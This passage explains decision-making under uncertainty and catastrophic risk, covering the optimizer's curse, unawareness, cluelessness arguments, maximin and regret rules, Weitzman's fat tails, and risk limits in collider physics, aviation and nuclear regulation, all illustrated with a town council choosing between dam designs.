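Critics can point to people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people often bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that if people used to be too deferential, the curse may have helped balance that. Neither reply settles whether people are too cautious or too bold in a particular case. But a town's decision not to build can usually be reversed later, unlike the release of the rabbits.

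### Where the prior comes from

The main objection to the Bayesian correction is that nobody knows the right prior. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from. titotal adds that an evaluator sees only estimates, which mix real differences with errors. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which recommends the correction, complained that the corrected estimates could also be wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) confirms that the guarantee fails when the prior is wrong. People who know little tend to choose a prior that is too wide, so they correct too little.

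But even a rough prior is better than using the raw estimates. Using them amounts to setting α to 1, as if the council had no reason to think a dam is more likely to be worth 100 million than 100 billion.

In *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post prompted by titotal's, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse makes the optimizer too optimistic about the results of its decisions, but does not mean the decisions are bad. This is right when the errors are similar for every option, but titotal's simulation and the 100 plans show that the choice itself can be bad when the errors differ.

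Gelman also describes two remedies that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied in 2007. One is a *hierarchical* model, which estimates the prior partly from the options themselves. The other is the *parametric bootstrap*, which generates artificial data from a fitted model to measure how much selection inflates the result. Smith and Winkler also use a hierarchical prior, and theirs moves each estimate toward a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the estimates. For the dams, those means are 60 and 83. If the council weights them equally and keeps the same α, the corrected values are 77 for A and 86 for B, so B still ranks first. However, three dams are far too few to estimate a prior well, and a hierarchical model works better with dozens of options.

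*Cross-fitting* corrects the estimate without a prior. Experimenters use half of the data to pick a winner and the other half to estimate its value, then swap the halves and average the results. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting removed the bias best when the options were about equally good, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. The paper also distinguishes this bias from *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. Uncorrected estimates did well at minimizing regret because they use all the data to find the winner.

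The council has no such data, because nobody can build design A a hundred times and see how it does. Its figures come from a model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that using a model to evaluate a choice can show large benefits that don't exist, even if the model is accurate, the data come from random assignment and the analysts split their sample.

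Charity evaluators face the same difficulty. GiveWell, which recommends charities using detailed cost estimates, does not apply a formal correction, partly because the distributions are hard to estimate. But it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programs by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks a full correction on top of this would correct for some of the same error twice, but doubts that GiveWell's separate adjustments to each charity account for the effect of choosing those with the highest estimates.

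The council can at least find out how much the prior matters. With a prior mean of 60 million and a standard deviation of 20 million, B ranks above A whenever the standard deviation of A's error is more than about 16 million. The engineers' forecasts for other new designs may let them judge whether it is that large, even if they can't defend the figure of 40 million.

A hidden flaw is harder to allow for. The council can use past failures to estimate roughly how often plans have flaws, but it also needs to know how much a flaw would raise a plan's score, and nobody can measure that for an unforeseen kind of mistake.

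## Choosing when some failures cannot be listed or given a probability

People have to allow for mistakes they haven't imagined. The council's engineers might know about soluble rock but be unsure whether any lies under their valley, or they might never have heard that rock can dissolve. The second case is *unawareness*, which means not having thought of a possibility.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in their current decision without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Early industrialists were unaware in this sense that burning coal could warm the planet. Someone who knows that landlords sometimes sell apartments, but forgets it when deciding whether to rent, is also unaware. Steele and Stefánsson treat these cases alike because a forgotten possibility affects a decision in the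 same way as an unknown one.

In one example, a conservationist in Australia is deciding whether to release a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus but overlooks the possibility that it will also eat native plants. Australians did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it controlled the cactus, but some other species they brought in to control pests caused harm.

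### The catch-all hypothesis

One remedy is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something I have not thought of", to the list and give it a probability. People tend to make this probability too small, as the fault-tree experiment showed. Even a higher probability is hard to use, because nobody can say how it should change with new evidence.

Suppose the keepers of an old dam find water seeping out near its foot. They give a 60% probability to a cracked drain, 30% to recent rain and 10% to something else. Then they notice that the water is muddy, which they would expect 10% of the time with a cracked drain and 20% of the time with rain. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each probability by the chance of muddy water if that explanation is right, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The drain and the rain each get 0.06 before rescaling. "Something else" gets 0.1 × L, where L is the chance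 of muddy water given a cause that nobody has thought of.

If L is 1%, the probability of "something else" falls to 0.001 ÷ 0.121, or less than 1%. If L is 100%, it rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.22, or 45%. Some unknown causes would make muddy water almost certain and others would never produce it, so the keepers have no good way to choose L.

Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can't form a clear idea of everything they have left out, because they would first need some grasp of the full set of possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson defends catch-alls. On her view, thinking of a new possibility means drawing a finer distinction, so "something else" splits into "soluble rock" and "something else again". Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest version, a *subjective catch-all*, which covers only what a person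 suspects they may have missed. On either view, the keepers still have no value for L.

### When a new possibility appears

Suppose instead that the keepers never listed "something else", and gave the drain a probability of two-thirds and the rain one-third. A visiting geologist then suggests soluble rock. The keepers can't use Bayes' rule to give this explanation a probability, because the rule only multiplies the probabilities they already have, and soluble rock had none.

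Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases. Learning usually eliminates possibilities, whereas here it adds one, which is why they call the rule "reverse". The new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to their size. If E and F are old possibilities that can't both be true, P is a probability before the discovery and P⁺ is one afterward, then:

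P(E) / P(F) = P⁺(E) / P⁺(F)

If the keepers give soluble rock a probability of 40%, the drain falls to 40% and the rain to 20%, so the drain is still twice as likely as the rain. The two economists derive the rule from assumptions about how a consistent person's choices would change as they discovered new possibilities.

The discovery can also be a new link between familiar things. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but had not considered that one could lead to the other.

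Reverse Bayesianism fails when the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between the old ones. In an example from *Beyond Uncertainty*, someone's partner says she has to work late, but is then seen entering their best friend's house. The person concludes that the two are having an affair, until another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party. This should make an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of the two probabilities to stay the same. The keepers have the same problem if dissolving rock also tends to crack drains. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for revising beliefs in such cases.

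A defender could limit the rule to discoveries that don't bear on the old comparison, but many important ones do. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability to give the new possibility, so the 40% was the keepers' own guess. And they can apply the rule only after somebody has thought of that possibility, which may be after the dam has collapsed.

### Expecting to be surprised

People can often predict that something will surprise them without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect more surprises in situations that are new, complicated or similar to ones that surprised them before. By that standard, the council should expect more surprises from the new design A than from the long-established C.

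Their main example is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this at close to the necessary scale, and its side effects are mostly unknown. They add a column headed "??" to the usual table of options and events. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every event she can name, but still refuse because of what she fears in the "??" column. She is maximizing expected value, with an allowance for the unknown. Karni and Vierø (2014) later gave a formal theory of this kind, in which people assign a probability to discovering something they can't yet imagine and a utility to whatever it turns out to be.

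The council's estimate of the chance of argument failure already allows for unforeseen causes of *collapse*. But a dam that stands could also cause harm nobody has thought of, as the bowls of water did. Suppose this harm would be as bad as losing the town. Design B was worth about 70 million, so it would be worse than not building if the chance of this harm were above 70 ÷ 100,070, or about 1 in 1,400. If not building could also have unforeseen effects, the council would have to compare the two chances.

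The council can use this calculation to work out how large the number must be to matter, but not how large it is. The "??" column has a similar limitation, because it can make almost any choice look reasonable. A policymaker who refuses to spray the particles must have put a low value on the unknown, and one who goes ahead must have put a higher value on it. The model fits both decisions equally well and doesn't show which is right.

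### DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgment

For some decisions, even the best guess about the unknown may not be good enough. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues this about people who try to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He concludes that this aim gives them no reason to prefer any strategy to another.

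He starts with the hypotheses people can think of, plus a catch-all, and divides each into more specific scenarios. He then uses every set of probabilities for these scenarios that the evidence allows, rather than choosing one. One set might give two scenarios 80% and 20%, and another might reverse those numbers. A strategy counts as better than its rival only if it has a higher expected value under every set. If each does better under some sets, the two are *incomparable*. This is different from being equal, because adding a small bonus to one strategy would break a tie but might leave incomparable strategies incomparable.

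He gives two reasons for thinking the range of reasonable probabilities is very wide. First, people discover possibilities in a biased way. They notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss, and some people may be biased toward action and others toward caution. Someone who has just learned of a drawback to their favorite project can't easily tell how many more to expect. Second, even the possibilities people have thought of are vague. "AI takes over" covers futures that differ enormously in value, and dividing it into narrower categories still leaves much unspecified.

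DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. He guesses that this research could change the probability that such systems permanently take over and colonize space by −2 to +1 percentage points. The research might succeed, but it might also make AI companies complacent or help them develop AI faster. He admits that he invented the numbers but argues that nobody has good grounds for a narrower range. His conclusion depends on how wide the ranges are. If someone could show that the change lies between −2 and −0.1 points, this particular doubt would disappear.

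The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online event in August 2026, invited replies to DiGiovanni. One reply defends acting on a best guess by arguing that his argument would also rule out ordinary decisions, such as eating a sandwich, since nobody has eliminated every unknown way it could kill them. DiGiovanni's answer is that people understand sandwiches well and have eaten many of them safely. The counterargument is that understanding the known dangers puts no limit on the unknown ones, and that past lunches are evidence only if one judges the next to be similar. The distant future may be a harder case of the same problem.

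Another part of the same defense is that forecasters can be fairly accurate when they give precise probabilities for wars and elections, even without a complete list of what could happen. Mathematicians often sense that a statement is true long before anyone can prove it, so a guess may rest on good reasons that the person can't explain. The unknown effects may also cancel out in expectation. Someone who can't see two piles of weights has no reason to expect either to be heavier, even though they almost certainly don't weigh exactly the same.

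These are good arguments for using best guesses about dams, but weaker ones for the distant future. DiGiovanni needs only a difference of degree, because he asks whether the uncertainty is large enough to reverse the comparison. Forecasters and mathematicians eventually learn from finding out whether they were right, but nobody gets such feedback about the next million years. The hidden piles are also an unusually simple case, since the stranger knows almost nothing about either, whereas someone with several strong but conflicting reasons can't assume that those reasons balance.

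Aldred (2026), in *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that the event's essay competition drew 76 entries and did not significantly change the three judges' minds. That is weak evidence for the original argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges and had credited another judge with some of the argument's key points.

### The opposite mistake

Other people argue that because nobody can predict how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. Scott Alexander calls this the *safe uncertainty fallacy* in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, and that society should "take the plunge".

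Alexander looks for a better version of the argument by imagining a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No such ship has ever come before, and it isn't clear which past events to count when estimating the danger. One could say that the ship is unlikely to kill everyone because disasters that do so are very rare. For AI, someone could point to a hundred major inventions that did not destroy humanity, while someone else could point to the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species replaced its human-like ancestors.

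One could also list 100 things the aliens might do, including killing everyone, and call the risk of that 1%. But a longer list would lower the estimate without making the ship any safer. Or one could treat the risk as zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to early claims that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

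Cowen's better point is that disasters are easier to describe than good outcomes, so people who argue about the future for a long time may become too pessimistic. This could be one of the biases DiGiovanni has in mind. It is a reason to lower a pessimistic estimate somewhat, but not to ignore the danger.

Alexander advises giving a 50% probability to any statement one knows nothing about. His objection to counting scenarios also applies to this advice, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The aliens could destroy us, help us or ignore us, and these can't all have a probability of 50%.

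### Three decision rules for the dam

The council can use a range of probabilities to admit its ignorance without assuming either safety or disaster. This approach has some theoretical support in work by the economist Asen Kochov. As Karni and Vierø describe it, a person who knows that their picture of the world is incomplete ends up with a set of probabilities rather than a single one.

The dams have the same values as before. Designs A, B and C are worth 100, 90 and 60 million if they stand, a collapse costs 100,000 million, and not building is worth zero. The stated risk of each design is one in a million. The risk of collapse if the safety argument is unsound stays at 1 in 5, but the chance that it is unsound now has a range:

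| Design | Lowest credible chance of argument failure | Earlier estimate | Highest credible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The three ranges move together because the council is mainly unsure how often dam safety arguments fail in general. If the chance for B is five times its earlier estimate, the chances for A and C are also five times their earlier estimates.

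At the top of the range, B's overall risk is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.000001 × 0.995, or about 0.001. Its expected value is then 0.999 × 90 − 0.001 × 100,000, or about −10 million. The other figures come from the same calculation, in millions:

| Option | Value at the lowest chances | Value at the earlier estimates | Value at the highest chances | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −100 | −901 | 951 |
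| B | 88 | 70 | −10 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 50 | 28 |
| Not building | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

Maximizing expected value at the earlier estimates means choosing B, which is worth 70 million compared with 58 million for C. *Maximin expected value* means calculating each option's expected value at the worst credible probability and choosing the option with the highest result. That option is C, at 50 million, compared with zero for not building, −10 million for B and −901 million for A.

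*Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one. At the lowest chances, B is best at 88 million, so choosing C would mean a regret of 88 − 60, or 28 million. At the highest chances, C is best at 50 million, so choosing B would mean a regret of 50 − (−10), or 60 million. The choice is again C.

Both rules would still pick C if the designs' outcomes varied independently within their ranges. Maximin depends only on each design's own worst case, so its choice would not change. C's largest regret would rise to 38 million, because B could be at its best while C was at its worst, but B's largest regret would rise to 90 million.

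Expected value has the advantage of taking all the probabilities into account, so an unlikely disaster counts for less than a likely one. Its weakness here is that the council has to settle on a single figure for each chance. The earlier estimates lie between the ends of the ranges, but that does not make them the averages. If the council thought the three columns equally likely, B would average 49 million and C 56 million, so C would also come first under expected value. B comes first only if its chance of argument failure averages less than about 1 in 600. Much of the disagreement between the rules therefore comes from how much weight they give the top of the range.

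Under maximin, the council doesn't have to weigh the values within the range, and it is guaranteed a minimum expected value as long as the range is right. But the rule ignores everything except the worst case. If another design were worth 49 million at its worst and 500 million otherwise, the council would still have to choose C. Whoever sets the top of the range also has great influence over the decision. If a critic persuaded the council that C's safety argument could have more than about a 1 in 330 chance of being unsound, the council would have to decide not to build. That claim wouldn't be absurd, since the earlier figure for an average new dam was 1 in 60.

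Minimax regret avoids some of this pessimism because it counts missed benefits as well as losses, but its result can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose an engineer proposes design D, worth 125 million at the lowest chances and −1,100 million at the highest. C's largest regret rises to 125 − 60, or 65 million, while B's stays at 60 million. Under this rule, the council would now choose B over C, although it has learned nothing new about either. This dependence is a serious drawback when the list of options is incomplete.

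DiGiovanni's test is less likely to select a single option. It eliminates A because B is better throughout the range, and it eliminates not building because C is better throughout the range. It can't choose between B and C, because each is better in part of the range. Ruling out A is still useful to a council that had been about to build it.

A pseudonymous essay that won a prize in the competition objected that under this test, a single dissenting set of probabilities can block a comparison. It proposed measuring *how much* better one option is. The measure is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value, divided by the sum of half the width of each range. For the dams, this is (55 − 39) ÷ (5 + 49), or about 0.3 in C's favor. One of the judges replied that in practice the ends of such ranges are too vague to support even a graded answer. In the dam example,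 moving the top of the range would change the 0.3.

### When to assume the worst

*A Core Precautionary Principle* (Stephen Gardiner, 2006) adapts conditions from the philosopher John Rawls for deciding when to use worst-case reasoning. The conditions are that people have little reliable information about the probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept some possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so people can't reject every plan by imagining a bizarre disaster.

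The council only partly meets these conditions. It has rough ranges for the probabilities, so it isn't completely ignorant of them. It might not care much about the extra 28 million that B could bring, though a poor town might. Losing the town is unacceptable and realistic, but it could also happen with C, at a worst-case risk of about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for B. If the council looked only at the worst possible *outcome*, all three dams would be equally bad. Gardiner's conditions fit best when the cautious option rules out the catastrophe, but C only makes it less likely.

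*Confidence and Decision* (Brian Hill, 2013) offers a less rigid approach, which Richard Bradley also develops in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). On this approach, people should rely on the beliefs they hold more confidently when more is at stake. They can use several ranges of probability, one inside another, and choose a wider range for a higher-stakes decision because they can be more confident that it is right, even though it is less precise.

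Suppose the council is moderately confident that B's chance of argument failure is between 0.0007 and 0.0015, with the ranges for A and C narrowed to match. At the top of this narrower range, B is worth about 60 million and C about 57 million, so even maximin picks B. The council is much more confident in the full range of 0.0001 to 0.005, where maximin picks C. If a collapse would only flood some fields, the narrower range might be good enough. Because there is a town below the dam, the council has a reason to use the wider one.

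This explains why a careful person might accept a rough estimate when choosing a restaurant but not when choosing a dam. It doesn't determine how much confidence a given decision requires. In Hill's account, that depends on how cautious the person is, so two councils with the same evidence and the same values for the dams could reasonably choose differently. A council that wanted B could also claim that the stakes were lower than they are. To guard against that, it could decide how much confidence it needs before it sees which design each range favors.

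### When the expected loss has no limit

So far, we have fixed the loss from a collapse at 100,000 million. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that the expected loss can be infinite if the loss has no upper limit. His argument depends on *structural uncertainty*, which means being unsure about the process that produces events, such as how much floods vary, as well as about which event will come next.

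Suppose the height of a river's worst flood each year follows a normal distribution, and the council knows its average and standard deviation. The chance of a flood more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million per year. If the council knows the average but has to estimate the standard deviation from only ten years of records, the chance of a flood more than five *estimated* standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,700, because those ten years might have been unusually calm. More records would bring the two chances closer, but for a high enough flood, the second would still be many times the first. Once the council accounts for its uncertainty about the standard deviation, its distribution for flood height has a heavy tail, which Weitzman calls "fat".

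A heavy tail matters most when losses grow quickly. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version of the mathematics. Let c be how much people can consume. A common formula for their utility is U(c) = c^(1−α) / (1 − α), where α measures how strongly they dislike risk. If α is above 1, utility falls toward minus infinity as c approaches zero. Suppose the probability density at very low levels of consumption is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a heavier tail. Multiplying utility by probability gives a contribution proportional to −c^(k+1−α). Added up all the way down to zero, these contributions have a finite total only if:

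k + 2 − α > 0

If α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. If α is 3.5 and k is 1, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. Suppose an analyst in the second case ignores every outcome in which consumption falls below 1% of today's level. The expected loss is then 18 in arbitrary units. It rises to 198 if the cutoff is lowered to 0.01%, and to 1,998 if the cutoff is lowered to 0.0001%. However low the analyst sets the cutoff, the outcomes below it are still likely enough to matter.

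Weitzman applied this to climate change. He combined 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and added a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated about a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over roughly two centuries. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and later research has made the highest warming figures look much less likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, not counting some slower effects that Weitzman included.

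Weitzman's mathematical point doesn't depend on those figures. Data from ordinary conditions provide little evidence about extreme ones, so estimates of the worst outcomes depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. He made the expected loss finite by limiting how bad the end of civilization could be, much as governments put a finite value on preventing a death, and he didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. How much to spend then depends on that limit, which may matter more than the interest rates economists usually argue about.

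Nordhaus had already replied, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions. In the later paper he shows that the result requires either a very heavy tail or a very strong dislike of risk. He also objects to assuming that utility can fall to minus infinity. Under that assumption, society should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid with a 1 in 10^20 chance of hitting the Earth. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

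He adds that the theorem doesn't compare policies. An infinite expected loss from asteroids would be no reason to act if nothing could stop the largest ones. He also looked for evidence that the tail is heavy enough and found none, though he thinks economists should keep looking. The climates of the distant past seem to put an upper limit on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and past economic collapses don't show a heavy enough tail either.

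The evidence from economic history is the weakest part of Nordhaus's reply, because a society has to survive a collapse to keep records of it. But he is right that an infinite expected loss can't guide a choice, since expected value can't rank options that all have one. Nordhaus and Weitzman are closer than they seem, because Weitzman also puts a limit on the loss. They still disagree about how high the limit should be and how likely the worst outcomes are.

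Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether extreme events determine a decision. A planner deciding how far from a fault to allow houses could first consider earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then those with at least a 0.1% chance, and so on. If the safe distance soon stops growing, the planner can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps doubling, the most extreme earthquakes determine the answer, and there is no best distance.

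The council can do something similar with the value it puts on the town. At the earlier estimates of argument failure, B has the highest expected value if a collapse would cost 100,000 million, but C has the highest if it would cost more than about 167,000 million. At 1,000,000 million, C is still worth about 39 million, while B is worth −111 million. So if the council puts a high enough value on the lives of the people below the dam, it can choose the safer design and still maximize expected value, without assuming the worst about the engineers. If its members can't agree on that value, they could instead set a maximum acceptable risk of collapse.

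## Setting a limit on risk that does not depend on the alternatives

Suppose the council decides, before it looks at the designs again, that it will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dam collapsing in its lifetime. By the earlier estimates, the risk is 1 in 500 for design A, 1 in 5,000 for B and 1 in 48,000 for C, so only C meets the limit. Choosing C over B gives up about 12 million in expected value, since B is worth 70 million and C 58 million.

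A *risk limit* of this kind doesn't change when the alternatives get better or worse. Regulators use such limits partly because the people who choose a dangerous plan are often not the people it endangers. The passengers of an unsafe airliner are no safer because the other designs were worse. A limit is also harder to manipulate than a comparison, because a grimmer flood forecast can make A look better than the alternatives but can't bring A's own risk below 1 in 10,000.

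Yudkowsky gave another reason in a reply to Shane Legg. He thought people can't see what a problem requires until they stop thinking about their rivals and time pressure, although in theory they could keep both in mind.

But a limit is cruder than an expected value. A limit of 1 in 10,000 rules out a dam with a risk of 1 in 9,900 and allows one with a risk of 1 in 10,100, no matter how much each dam is worth. And if ten towns each build a dam that just meets the limit, the chance of losing at least one town is about 1 in 1,000.

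### Kent's criticism of the collider papers

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asked how improbable a global catastrophe has to be before physicists may go ahead with an experiment. He was responding to the safety papers for RHIC, a collider that some people feared would make strangelets. Arnon Dar's team had put the risk at less than 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". With about 6 billion people alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths (0.00000002 × 6 billion).

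Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero, because a bound gives only the highest value that the evidence allows. He tests a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. He thought no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. For anyone averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. The leader of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

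One could object that governments approve roads and tunnels knowing that some people will die. Kent accepts that large benefits might justify a risk, but they can't make the risk negligible. Nobody had defended RHIC by arguing that its benefits were worth 120 lives.

Another group, led by Wit Busza, relied on the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for billions of years. One of the group's bounds allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, and in the first version of its paper the group said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how the confusion arose. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous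 strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticisms, Busza's group withdrew the reassurance. In its revised paper, the group did not try to decide what limit was acceptable, though it still thought its theoretical arguments ruled out a disaster. Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and as far as he knew, the laboratory never asked for approval again. He does not report that Dar's team withdrew its reassurance.

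To find a suitable limit, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste, which did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths per year. Dividing by the world population of 6 billion gives a limit of about 10^−15 per year for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, which is about two million times lower than the bound from Dar's team.

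Counting future people makes the limit even stricter. If 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, its destruction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, and the limit falls to about 10^−22 per year. Kent offers this only as a crude starting point and concedes that even 10^−15 might be too strict once we count the benefits of research.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) agrees that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be, but his limit is far looser. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the human species. With 8 billion people alive, that limit would allow 800 expected deaths.

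Some officials at CERN and at Brookhaven, RHIC's laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent objects that a risk nobody chose does not justify adding one that people could easily avoid. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse those deaths as a small addition.

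At least one scientist seems to have set a limit much earlier. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

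Kent could find no basis for the calculated figure. In their report, the physicists argued that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but they gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still takes the interview as evidence of what risk Compton found acceptable, since Compton apparently never corrected it. But a limit offers little protection if the person who sets it can also make up a risk estimate that falls below it.

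Kent therefore wanted people to agree on risk limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, to study well in advance whether the experiment meets them, and to involve experts with no stake in the result. Such experts can be hard to find. Kent himself received financial support from CERN while he worked on the paper, though this support evidently didn't soften his criticism.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

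Aviation regulators set their limit in advance. A failure that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", which in the European rules means an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, according to a summary by the training company Sassofia (2024). Sassofia also describes such a failure as one so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of one type.

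The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the number was calculated. The aim is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can account for a hundredth of that total. The council could similarly set a limit for the whole region and divide it among the ten towns.

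The one-in-a-billion requirement doesn't seem excessive when applied to a whole fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that at least one of them will suffer a given failure of this kind.

The regulators don't rely on calculated probabilities alone. Designers must assume that any single part could fail during any flight, however unlikely that is. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also describes an exception for emergency evacuation equipment. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, so the agency requires particular design features instead. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can show compliance with the underlying regulation in other ways.

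Britain's approach to nuclear risk came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, whose 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did (HSE 1988). In this framework, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

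Suppose engineers could spend 3 million to halve design C's risk of 1 in 48,000. The expected saving is about 1 million, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would rule out the change. Under ALARP, the council has to ask whether paying three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. With a whole town at stake, it probably isn't. ALARP depends on the alternatives, because engineers have to ask what else they could do, but a risk above the ceiling is unacceptable whatever the alternatives are.

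The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now applies this framework. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* are mostly guidance, although some refer to legal requirements. The consultancy Risktec explains in *The new safety assessment principles* that the figures, apart from the legal limits, are targets for operators to meet as far as is reasonably practicable. The 2014 edition of ONR's principles includes a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. The total risk of such accidents should be below 1 in 100,000 per year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

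The two kinds of limit can give different answers for the same dam. Suppose each dam lasts 50 years and a collapse would kill everyone in the town:

| Design | Risk over 50 years | Risk per year | Below 1 in 10,000 per year for each resident? | Below 1 in 100,000 per year for 100 or more deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 500 | 1 in 25,000 | Yes | No |
| B | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250,000 | Yes | Yes |
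| C | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 2.4 million | Yes | Yes |

Even A meets the limit for individuals, which does not account for everyone dying at once. The council's limit for losing the town is 1 in 500,000 per year, which is stricter than either of the other limits. None of the designs reaches the ideal of 1 in 10 million, so a British nuclear regulator would expect the engineers to keep looking for ways to make C safer.

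### How much testing a small risk requires

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a plan meets it. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

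A test in which nothing goes wrong gives less reassurance than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that its chance of running for a time t without failing is e^(−λt). Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the rate and treats every value as equally likely. After the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours is:

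t₀ / (t₀ + t)

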